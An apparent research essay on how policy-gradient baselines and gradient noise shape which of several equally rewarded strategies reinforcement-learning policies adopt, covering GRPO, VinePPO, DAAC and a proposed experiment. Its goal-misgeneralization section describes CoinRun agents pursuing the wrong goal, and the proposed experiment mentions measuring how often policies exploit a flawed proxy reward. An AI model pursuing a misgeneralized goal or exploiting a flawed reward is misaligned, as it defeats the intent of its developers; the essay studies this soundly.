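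A softmax table was trained with GRPO on a problem with three correct answers. When all answers started equally likely, the policy concentrated on an arbitrary correct answer. When one correct answer started more likely than the others, the policy concentrated on that one.

Only the first result requires noise. To see why, take a softmax table with two correct actions and one wrong one. Let $\delta=\theta_1-\theta_2$ be the first correct action's lead over the second, and $Z$ the total probability of a correct action. The exact gradient changes $\delta$ at the rate

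$$(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-Z).$$

When two correct actions are equally likely, the average gradient favors neither. Noise gives one of them a lead, which the average gradient then enlarges. For example, a 51:49 split becomes about 59:41 as the success rate rises from 10% to 99%. This growth is the same with every baseline.

The baseline controls how fast noise creates the lead. At a tie, a single sample changes $\delta$ with variance $Z(1-b)^2$ per unit of squared step size. With a 90% success rate, this gives:

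| Baseline | Total gradient variance | Variance of the change in $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.451 | 0.900 |
| 0.79 (minimum-variance) | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 (value baseline) | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0 |

Total variance is a poor guide to how quickly a tie between correct answers will break. The minimum-variance baseline has the least noise overall, but about four times as much noise between the correct answers as the value baseline. With a baseline of 1, the tie never breaks, because only wrong answers produce updates, and those updates raise the probability of both correct answers equally.

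With GRPO, a model can come to favor one of several equally rewarded strategies only while it still makes mistakes, because groups with equal rewards produce no update. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* adds a penalty for dividing probability unevenly among correct answers. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the penalty raised Pass@64 on the 2024 AIME exam by up to 10 percentage points.

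*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a related case, in which training rewards whichever answer is most common in a group of samples. The answers aren't truly tied, since the more common one earns more, but the case shows that a baseline can completely change which samples move a policy. With two possible answers and groups of three, unanimous groups supply the whole average update if there is no baseline, and none of it if the baseline is the group's mean reward. The paper's formulas imply that the average update still points the same way with the group-mean baseline, but is two thirds the size.

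### Random choice and selection

In the two-action tie, each action is equally likely to win. This *random choice* makes runs differ from one another without favouring any kind of policy. The flatness argument depends on *selection*, where one strategy wins more often than the other. If the average gradient is zero, selection can happen only if the strategies differ in gradient noise.

The blog post *SGD's Bias* (johnswentworth, 2021) compares SGD to a grain of pollen in unevenly heated water. The grain gets knocked around more in the warm part, so it leaves sooner and spends more of its time in the cold part. Similarly, SGD should spend more time where the gradient noise is low.

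Suppose a parameter starts at zero and takes random steps along a line where the reward is constant. Its steps are 0.1 long when it is left of zero and 0.05 long when it is right of zero.

| Measure | Quieter side's share |
|---|---|
| Runs that reach a distance of 10 on this side first | 50% |
| Runs on this side after many updates, with no limit on distance | 67% |
| Time on this side in the long run, with walls at equal distances | 80% |

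In the second row, the average position is still zero because runs on the noisy side are typically twice as far out. The parameter is slower to leave the quieter side, but the noise doesn't push it there. The first row shows that this doesn't help the quieter strategy take hold first, so noise doesn't select between the strategies if training stops as soon as one takes hold.

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that slower movement doesn't always lead to accumulation. The gaps in a pile of rocks are hard for air molecules to leave but just as hard to enter, so the air there is no denser. Participants suggested that accumulation depends on whether the size of a step is set by where it starts or where it ends. SGD computes each step from the current parameters, so the pollen is the better analogy.

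johnswentworth acknowledged having little theory or evidence about what this bias favours, apart from low gradient noise. In policy-gradient training, low noise need not go with behaviour that anyone would want. Suppose one action always pays 1 and another pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average rewards are equal, and 1 is both the value baseline and the minimum-variance baseline. With that baseline, the gradient variance is 0.081 when the policy chooses the steady action 90% of the time, and only 0.009 when it chooses the gamble 90% of the time. Training is slower to leave the gamble because a likely action has a small score, so its variable rewards hardly move the parameter.

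Without a baseline, the two variances are 0.171 and 0.099, a ratio of 1.7. Baseline error contributes 0.09 to each. Removing it leaves variances of 0.081 and 0.009, a ratio of 9. A better baseline therefore makes the policy wander less, but the remaining noise is more uneven.

### Noise and simpler networks

Noise can also vanish at parameter settings where the network is simpler. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies settings that SGD can't leave once it reaches them. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, the network has one fewer distinct neuron. Every training example changes both neurons in the same way, so they stay identical whatever the batch.

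Near such a setting, the noise in the difference between the two neurons is proportional to the difference itself. This noise can pull training toward the setting even when the average gradient points away from it. Suppose each update is equally likely to multiply the difference by 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average difference grows. But one update of each kind multiplies the difference by 0.9, so in a typical run it shrinks by about 5% per update. After 100 updates, the difference has typically fallen to 0.5% of its starting value, while the average across runs has grown about 130-fold because of a few extreme runs.

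Chen and colleagues prove that strong enough noise can hold training at such a setting even if that setting is a local maximum of the loss. In two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, they found large clusters of nearly identical neurons after training. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. Keeping the rate high for longer before lowering it also left fewer, and improved test accuracy. In a linear model, they traced this benefit to noise that stopped the network from learning weak patterns, which were mostly errors in the training data.

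But changing the batch size had complicated effects on the number of distinct neurons. In the paper's theory, the learning rate and batch size affect the noise only through their ratio, so smaller batches should have acted like higher learning rates. This mismatch makes it harder to apply the result to baselines, which change the noise but not the learning rate.

These experiments are supervised, but the mechanism also applies to policy gradients, because identical neurons have identical scores there too. For example, suppose a Gaussian policy has mean $uv$, a spread of 0.1 and a target of 1, and $u$ and $v$ start at the same value near zero. With a step size of 0.02, a typical update under the value baseline increases both parameters by about 4%, and the policy learns. With a baseline of 1, a typical update shrinks them by about 5%, and the mean action stays near zero. Noise from a bad baseline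 can therefore keep a policy simple, though here it also greatly reduces the reward. No one seems to have tested whether such noise also favours the simpler of two policies that earn the same reward.

### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives the best-known examples of equally rewarded strategies that later diverge. The researchers trained PPO policies on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the policies still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the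 wrong goal.

The policy's preference for going right over seeking the coin was consistent across random seeds, so it wasn't a random choice, but gradient noise need not have caused it. Langosco and colleagues attribute the result to the biases of the network and training algorithm, which make some goals easier to learn. Going right is probably easier to learn than recognizing a coin, so the average gradient could have produced this preference early in training, when the policy still failed often and the two strategies weren't yet equally rewarded. Once going right earned the full reward, there was little training signal left for learning about coins.

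A small difference in reward was enough to weaken the preference. Policies pursued the coin much more often when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the policy to find them throughout the level.

The critic, whose predictions serve as PPO's baseline, learned a different wrong goal from the policy's. It gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. But the coin was always by the wall in training, so the critic's mistake would not have made the baseline less accurate there.

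### When the seed decides

Langosco and colleagues also trained policies to find a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The policies chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 policies on a simpler version of the task and found that this preference depends on the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

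The policies receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. A policy can therefore find the yellow line through either channel and earn the same reward. When a green line replaced the red one, many policies chose the line while others still chose the gem. The choice looked much more random when policies trained on the yellow line had to choose between a red and a green line on a plain black background. They split roughly evenly, although many showed no strong preference.

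Of 512 policies trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. But the seed set both the initial weights and the training levels, so these experiments can't show how much of the variation between policies came from gradient noise.

In a supervised experiment, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. Neither affected accuracy on familiar kinds of data, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar kinds, by similar amounts. The largest differences exceeded 90 percentage points. Since data order is a source of gradient noise, this is good evidence that noise can decide how an individual network generalizes, though each comparison used only three seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025)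 examines the same kind of variation in medical imaging, where it makes it harder to tell whether one model is really better than another.

### From simple policies to complex ones

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of why training might systematically favour simple policies. They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between a policy's average return and the best possible one. They measure complexity by the *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$, which describes how quickly the volume of nearby parameters with regret within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases. If regret rises like $\theta^2$ around a solution with a single parameter $\theta$, this volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If regret rises like $\theta^4$, $\lambda=\tfrac14$.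 A solution with a lower $\lambda$ is simpler in this sense, and its parameters can vary more without changing regret much.

They prove that an idealized Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings against $n$ observed episodes, prefers solutions with a low value of

$$nG+\lambda\log n,$$

where $G$ is the regret. For small $n$, a simple policy can beat a better but more complex one. If two policies have equal regret, the simpler one wins by a factor of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity. With a difference of 1 and 1,000 episodes, that is about 1,000 to 1, which is strong selection.

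An experiment tested whether real training behaves similarly by using REINFORCE to train a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. Policies first moved up or left at random, then took direct routes to the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, estimates of $\lambda$ averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in these three stages. A developer who stopped training during the second stage would get a policy that heads for the corner, much like goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

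In the last stage of every run, the estimated complexity gradually fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed. Label noise causes a similar drift among models that fit their training data perfectly. The runs used no baseline, so successful episodes kept producing updates as long as the policy varied its actions. The noise in these updates might have caused the fall, but there were no runs with a baseline for comparison. If behaviour really stayed the same, the noise only affected which parameter settings produced that policy.

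The theory doesn't depend on gradient noise. The Bayesian learner assigns more probability to simple solutions because they take up more of the parameter space, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely SGD follows this learner.

### Preferences built into the network

The main alternative to selection by noise is that a network's structure already makes some functions much more likely than others. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard and Valle-Pérez, 2020) compared the probability that SGD trains a supervised network to a particular function that fits the training data with the probability that a Bayesian learner produces the same function. The Bayesian learner in effect draws parameters at random and keeps those that fit the data. The two probabilities correlated remarkably well, and the Bayesian learner was already strongly biased towards simple functions with low error. The paper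 concludes that networks generalize primarily because of the relation between parameters and functions, not because of a special property of SGD.

An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), reports a similar match for two variants of SGD learning a rule on binary inputs. It also discusses possible signs that SGD sometimes differs from random sampling.

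This is evidence against noise strongly favouring one function, but not against it affecting individual runs. If three quarters of the parameter settings that fit the data compute one function and the rest compute another, about three quarters of runs might learn the first function regardless of the noise, but the noise could still determine which runs those are. That would also explain how data order can change an individual network's behaviour so much while the overall frequencies depend mainly on the architecture. A baseline that reduces noise would then make each run's outcome depend more on the initial weights, without making either function more common across many runs.

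In the two-action tie, for example, a baseline of 1 exactly preserves a run's initial 60% preference for one action. With no baseline and a step size of 0.1, nearly 40% of runs that start with this preference favour the other action after 1,000 updates. Fewer than 5% do so if they start with a 90% preference.

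## What trained agents show when the baseline changes

Most experiments that compare baselines measure which one trains a policy faster or to a higher score. They show how much noise a baseline removes and whether that helps training. Only a few also compare how well policies with the same training performance do on new problems.

### How much noise a baseline removes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, a method for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. It averages the scores of only the correct answers, which gives hard prompts more weight. It then subtracts the average score of all answers in the group as a baseline. The researchers saved hundreds of answers to each prompt, drew groups of 4 to 128 from them, and estimated the gradient's total variance with and without the baseline. The baseline lowered the variance on mazes and two sets of maths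 problems, especially in small groups. In large groups, the two variances seemed to converge.

The baseline may still reduce noise in large groups, even though the two variances converge. Both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so the gap between them would narrow even if the baseline always removed the same fraction of the noise. Each variance estimate used only four gradients, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

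For ordinary policy gradients, we can estimate the fraction of the variance that the value baseline removes. Suppose rewards are 0 and 1, the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, and correct and incorrect answers have equally long scores on average. If the squared average gradient is negligible, the variance is proportional to $p$ without a baseline and to $p(1-p)$ with the value baseline. The value baseline therefore removes a fraction $p$ of the variance, which is 90% on a prompt the model solves 90% of the time and 10% on one it solves 10% of the time. The same calculation gives the same fraction for MaxRL when groups are large.

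In the two-action example at $p=0.9$, by contrast, the value baseline is 64 times noisier than no baseline, because the only correct action is so likely that its score is tiny. A language model can write a correct answer in many ways, each unlikely, so the scores of correct answers stay large. The MaxRL measurements suggest that the two-action example is a poor guide to language models in this respect.

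Older measurements on simulated robots suggest a different conclusion about how much a better baseline could help. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the gradient noise into parts caused by the states the policy visits, the actions it samples there, and what happens afterwards. In a simple task with a moving point mass, the value baseline greatly reduced the noise from the sampled actions, and most of the remaining noise came from later events. Later events were also the largest source of noise for a simulated humanoid when the update used the full discounted return.

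Tucker and colleagues also found that learned baselines left much more noise than exact ones. But Gong and colleagues found that removing all the baseline error from groups of eight answers would reduce a language model's gradient noise by at most 12%. Improving the baseline may therefore matter more for a robot trained with a learned critic than for a language model trained with a group mean.

The 2018 paper also shows that researchers can easily misjudge why a new baseline helps. Several groups had reported better training with baselines that depend on the action as well as the state, and credited the gains to lower variance. Tucker and colleagues examined the code for three of these methods and found that it departed from the published formulas in ways that introduced bias. The gains depended on those departures, and the learned action-dependent baselines didn't significantly reduce the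 variance.

### Better training with less baseline error

Zhang and colleagues tested their combination of a value model and a group average on maths problems. The model they trained this way learned faster than with GRPO or a variant called DAPO, and did better on six sets of test problems, by more than 10% on some of them. Their method also used fewer answers per prompt. It started with 4 and sampled up to 16 where the value model and the answers disagreed, while GRPO always sampled 16.

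The policy's entropy also stayed higher than with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues think that noisy gradients can force a model into local optima and that their less noisy gradients prevented this. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL also kept entropy higher than GRPO did, with larger gradients, so small, steady gradients are not the only way to preserve entropy.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of answers per prompt. Groups of 4 and 8 with the combined baseline beat GRPO with groups of 16, but training failed to converge with groups of 1 and 2. All the runs sampled the same number of answers per update, so a run with groups of 4 used four times as many prompts as GRPO. Using more prompts also reduces the noise from sampling them.

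The combined baseline also changes which answers produce updates. Rewards in these experiments were 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If all four answers in a group are correct, GRPO doesn't update the policy. But if the value model predicted an average reward of 0.6, the combined baseline stays at 0.6, and all four answers become more likely. On the commitment view, this difference could matter even if total variance were the same.

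The failures with very small groups are also hard to interpret, because those runs differed from the others in their average updates as well as their noise. The method gives an answer's own reward some weight in its baseline. Suppose the value model predicts an average reward of 0.5 and the only sampled answer is wrong, with a reward of −1. The baseline falls to about −0.33, so the reward minus the baseline is −0.67 instead of −1.5.

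Mishra and colleagues ran a simpler comparison, training a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using GRPO with 2, 4 or 8 answers per prompt and three seeds per group size. Training accuracy rose faster with larger groups, as the standard view predicts. But a larger group also averages the gradient over more answers, so the faster rise may not be due to the better baseline alone. Training accuracy also doesn't measure whether the policies would behave differently on new problems.

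### Equal training accuracy, different test accuracy

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, come closer to testing whether noise affects what a policy learns. They noticed that a program can restart a language model from any point in an answer, so it can estimate the value of a partial answer without a critic. VinePPO samples $K$ fresh continuations from that point and averages their rewards. It then uses these estimates to judge each step of a solution:

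$$\text{PPO: }\ R-\hat V(\text{text before the step}),\qquad \text{VinePPO: }\ \hat V(\text{text after the step})-\hat V(\text{text before the step}).$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if wrong, and $\hat V$ is an estimated value. PPO used the full return in these runs. Before clipping and normalization, both estimates give the same average gradient, so the experiment comes close to comparing noise alone, though the noise comes from the return as well as the baseline.

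Suppose a step leaves the probability of success unchanged at $p$. The return minus an exact value baseline then has variance $p(1-p)$, because the rest of the answer may succeed or fail by chance. The corresponding difference in VinePPO has variance $2p(1-p)/K$ with $K$ continuations, which is 22% as large at the default of $K = 9$.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each method sampled 64 answers to every training problem. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so faster training alone can't explain the difference.

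This counts against the idea that gradient noise generally improves generalization. But the result doesn't fit the standard view well either, since on that view two methods with the same average gradient should learn similar policies at different speeds. One possible explanation is that noise made generalization worse. When an answer is correct, PPO can reinforce steps that didn't help produce it, including details specific to that training problem. With 64 answers to each problem, a network might learn some of these details instead of a general method. Kazemnejad and colleagues similarly attribute the result to better identification of the steps that matter, but they don't test whether the other policies learned irrelevant details.

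Other explanations are possible. VinePPO reached a given accuracy while staying closer to the original model, and this alone might improve generalization. It also sampled many extra continuations of the training problems, although it used them only to estimate values. Each accuracy figure is an average over 16 rounds of sampling answers from the trained model, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

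The improvement may also have little to do with the baseline. The PPO critic explained 70–90% of the variation in the true values. If the true probabilities of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a critic that explained 80% of the variation would have a mean squared error of about 0.017, while the noise in the return would have an average variance of about 0.167. A perfect critic would remove only about 9% of their sum, whereas VinePPO also removes most of the noise in the return. The critic's errors would matter more if most partial answers were almost certain to succeed or fail.

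Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared $K=1$, 3 and 9 in the smaller model, and more continuations led to higher accuracy on both datasets. This experiment is even closer to changing the noise alone, since $K$ doesn't affect the average gradient before clipping and normalization. But they didn't compare the three settings at equal training accuracy, so faster learning could explain the difference.

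Normalization probably gave the runs with less noise larger steps in the right direction, which makes faster learning likely. Both PPO and VinePPO divided the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. If sampling noise accounts for most of that deviation, raising $K$ from 1 to 9 cuts the deviation to about a third and makes the average step about three times as large.

The experiments also included RestEM, which trains a model on its own correct answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. RestEM makes correct answers more likely but never directly makes wrong ones less likely. It overfitted the training problems near the end of training. This may fit the commitment view, if repeating early successes leads to memorization. However, RestEM also makes eight passes over each set of saved answers, which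 could cause overfitting with any baseline.

### When learning the baseline changes the policy

Training a critic can also change the policy directly. Programs that learn from images often use one network for both the policy and the value baseline, so learning to predict values changes the features that the policy uses. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this causes overfitting.

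Their example is Ninja, a game in which the goal is always to the right. The best action is the same at the start of two different levels, but a PPO policy takes 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. Because later rewards count for less, the start of the shorter level has a higher value. The agent can't see the whole level, so to predict the value it has to recognize which level it is in, perhaps from the colour of the background. If the policy uses the same features, it may come to depend on details that are irrelevant in a new level.

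Raileanu and Fergus proposed DAAC, which uses a separate network to predict values. Training the policy network on policy gradients alone usually works badly, because the gradients are too noisy for the network to learn good features. DAAC therefore also trains the policy network to predict advantages, which depend less on the length of a level than values do. They tested DAAC on 16 games with 200 training levels each, using ten seeds. The scores below are relative to PPO.

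| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG, which trains the policy network to predict values in a separate phase | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |

PPG did better than DAAC on the training levels and worse on unseen ones, as we would expect if learning to predict values made the policy depend on details of the training levels. A more direct test used a version of DAAC whose policy network predicted values instead of advantages. This version kept the separate value network that supplied the baseline, but did worse than DAAC on unseen levels in four games with five seeds. So a more accurate baseline alone doesn't explain why DAAC does better on unseen levels.

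In another experiment in the same paper, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game and found that policies with less accurate value predictions did better on unseen levels. This correlation does not show that baseline noise is useful, because the number of levels affects both measures. With more levels, values are harder to memorize and the policy sees a wider range of situations. Raileanu and Fergus interpret the correlation as a sign of overfitting in shared features, not as a benefit of noise.

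These results show that comparing an accurate critic with an inaccurate one can be misleading if the critic shares features with the policy. DAAC predicted values accurately and performed well on unseen levels, so an accurate baseline doesn't necessarily make a policy generalize badly. The results don't favour any of the three views about noise.

### What else changes with the baseline

A more accurate baseline usually makes training faster, so two runs that stop after the same number of updates may be at different stages of learning. Comparing them at the same training return is better, much as Kazemnejad and colleagues compared runs at the same training accuracy. But two policies with equal returns can still differ in how random their actions are. A more random policy may solve more problems when given many attempts, even if it hasn't learned more, and it produces different gradient noise.

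Comparing policies at equal entropy as well would remove this difference, but it could also hide a real effect of the baseline. On the commitment view, a low baseline changes which policy a run learns partly by reducing entropy early. Researchers should report results before and after matching entropy, along with how many runs never reached the chosen return. If they left those runs out, a baseline whose runs often get stuck could look as good as one whose runs never do.

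Less noise can also lead to larger steps, through Adam, normalized advantages or the developer's choice of step size. An experiment should first keep the step size fixed to measure the effect of noise, then tune the step size for each baseline to see what would happen in practice.

Other settings can even reverse the direction of an effect. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) trained policies in a simulated environment and varied the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Lower discount factors gave better test performance when the environment was predictable, while higher ones worked better when it was random. In the game CoinRun, making the policy's actions more random narrowed the range of batch sizes that worked. Comparing baselines at only one combination of step size, batch size and entropy reward could easily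 give an unrepresentative answer.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with an accurate value baseline and add noise in controlled ways. The researchers could then compare six kinds of run:

| Run | Change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | Learning with an accurate value baseline |
| Symmetric noise | For each sampled action, raise or lower the baseline by $d$ at random | Baseline noise that favours neither repeating nor avoiding the sampled action |
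| Low baseline | Lower the baseline by a constant | Updates that favour repeating the sampled action |
| High baseline | Raise the baseline by a constant | Updates that favour trying other actions |
| Smaller batches | Use fewer samples per update | Noise from states and returns as well as actions |
| Parameter noise | Add equal random noise to every parameter's gradient | Total variance without the usual directions of gradient noise |

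All the runs except the reference should have the same total gradient variance. For the low and high baselines, this usually requires constants of different sizes, because the value baseline $V$ isn't in general the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$. Symmetric noise adds $d^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$ to the variance. In a single state, a constant change $\delta$ adds the same amount if

$$(V-b^*+\delta)^2=(V-b^*)^2+d^2 .$$

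In the two-action example at $p=0.9$, $V$ is 0.9 and $b^*$ is 0.1. With $d=1$, the solutions are about $\delta=0.48$ and $\delta=-2.08$, which give baselines of 1.38 and −1.18. Raising and lowering the value baseline by 1 would make the variance 81 times as large with the high baseline as with the low one, so the comparison would be unfair. In a task with many states, researchers could measure the gradient variance at intervals and adjust the constants until the two variances match.

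Parameter noise would probably behave very differently from baseline noise of the same total variance. Mishra and colleagues measured each answer's contribution to the gradient and found that the contributions within a group lay mostly along about two directions, even with eight answers. Parameter noise would spread the same variance over every direction, so most of it would probably have little effect.

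The runs should use plain gradient ascent with a fixed step size and a single pass over each batch. They should not normalize the advantages, since subtracting the batch average would cancel any constant shift in the baseline. The baseline should come from a separate network or, better, from many sampled episodes. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with PPO and Adam to see whether any effect remains in an ordinary training system.

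The experiment needs at least two tasks. In one, a mediocre strategy should be easier to find than the best one, so that runs can fail by committing to it early. In the other, two strategies should earn the same training reward but behave differently after training, as in CoinRun. The researchers could also train on a proxy reward with a known flaw and measure how often policies exploit the flaw.

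A few seeds won't be enough. If half the reference runs learn one of two equally rewarded strategies, detecting a change to 60% with 80% power takes about 390 runs of each kind. Detecting a change to 70% takes about 93. That many runs is feasible for small networks, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 policies. Using the same sets of initial weights for every kind of run would also help separate the effect of noise from the effect of initialization.

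The researchers should then test the policies on unseen levels and measure their true reward. They should measure sharpness in the ordinary way and also with a measure that doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. It would also help to examine the networks' internals, for example by testing whether they can decode the coin's position in CoinRun from the policy network's activations when the coin isn't at the end of the level.

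### What each view predicts

The researchers could help to separate the views further by adding noise only during the first tenth of training in some runs, and only after the return has levelled off in others. Early commitment should matter most while training could still lead to different strategies. Most of the mechanisms that favour flat solutions need noise after the policy has reached a high reward.

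| Comparison at equal training return | If noise favours flat policies | If noise only costs time | If baselines act through early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise and the reference | Noisy runs are flatter and do better on unseen levels | The policies are similar, but noisy runs take longer | Any difference is smaller than with a low baseline |
| Low and high baselines | Both have similar effects | Both cause similar delays | Runs with a low baseline get stuck at the mediocre strategy more often |
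| Parameter noise and symmetric noise | Parameter noise has a weaker effect | Neither has a lasting effect | Neither has much lasting effect |
| Noise only at the start | Most of the effect disappears | Runs recover | A low baseline still has a lasting effect |
| Noise only after the return levels off | Policies move towards flatter solutions | Policies recover when the noise stops | There is little effect |

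The predictions for the low and high baselines are approximate, because the two baselines can produce noise in different directions even when the total variance is the same. Measuring the covariance of the noise would show how much this affects the predictions.

Runs with smaller batches would help show whether results from supervised learning apply. If smaller batches changed how policies behaved on unseen levels but symmetric baseline noise of equal variance didn't, the effect would probably come from sampling states or returns. A better baseline would then be safe, even though gradient noise in general affected what the policy learned.

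A very large $d$ could change the policy even if the differences between commonly used baselines are too small to change it, so the researchers should include realistic amounts of noise, such as the error in a mean of eight answers.
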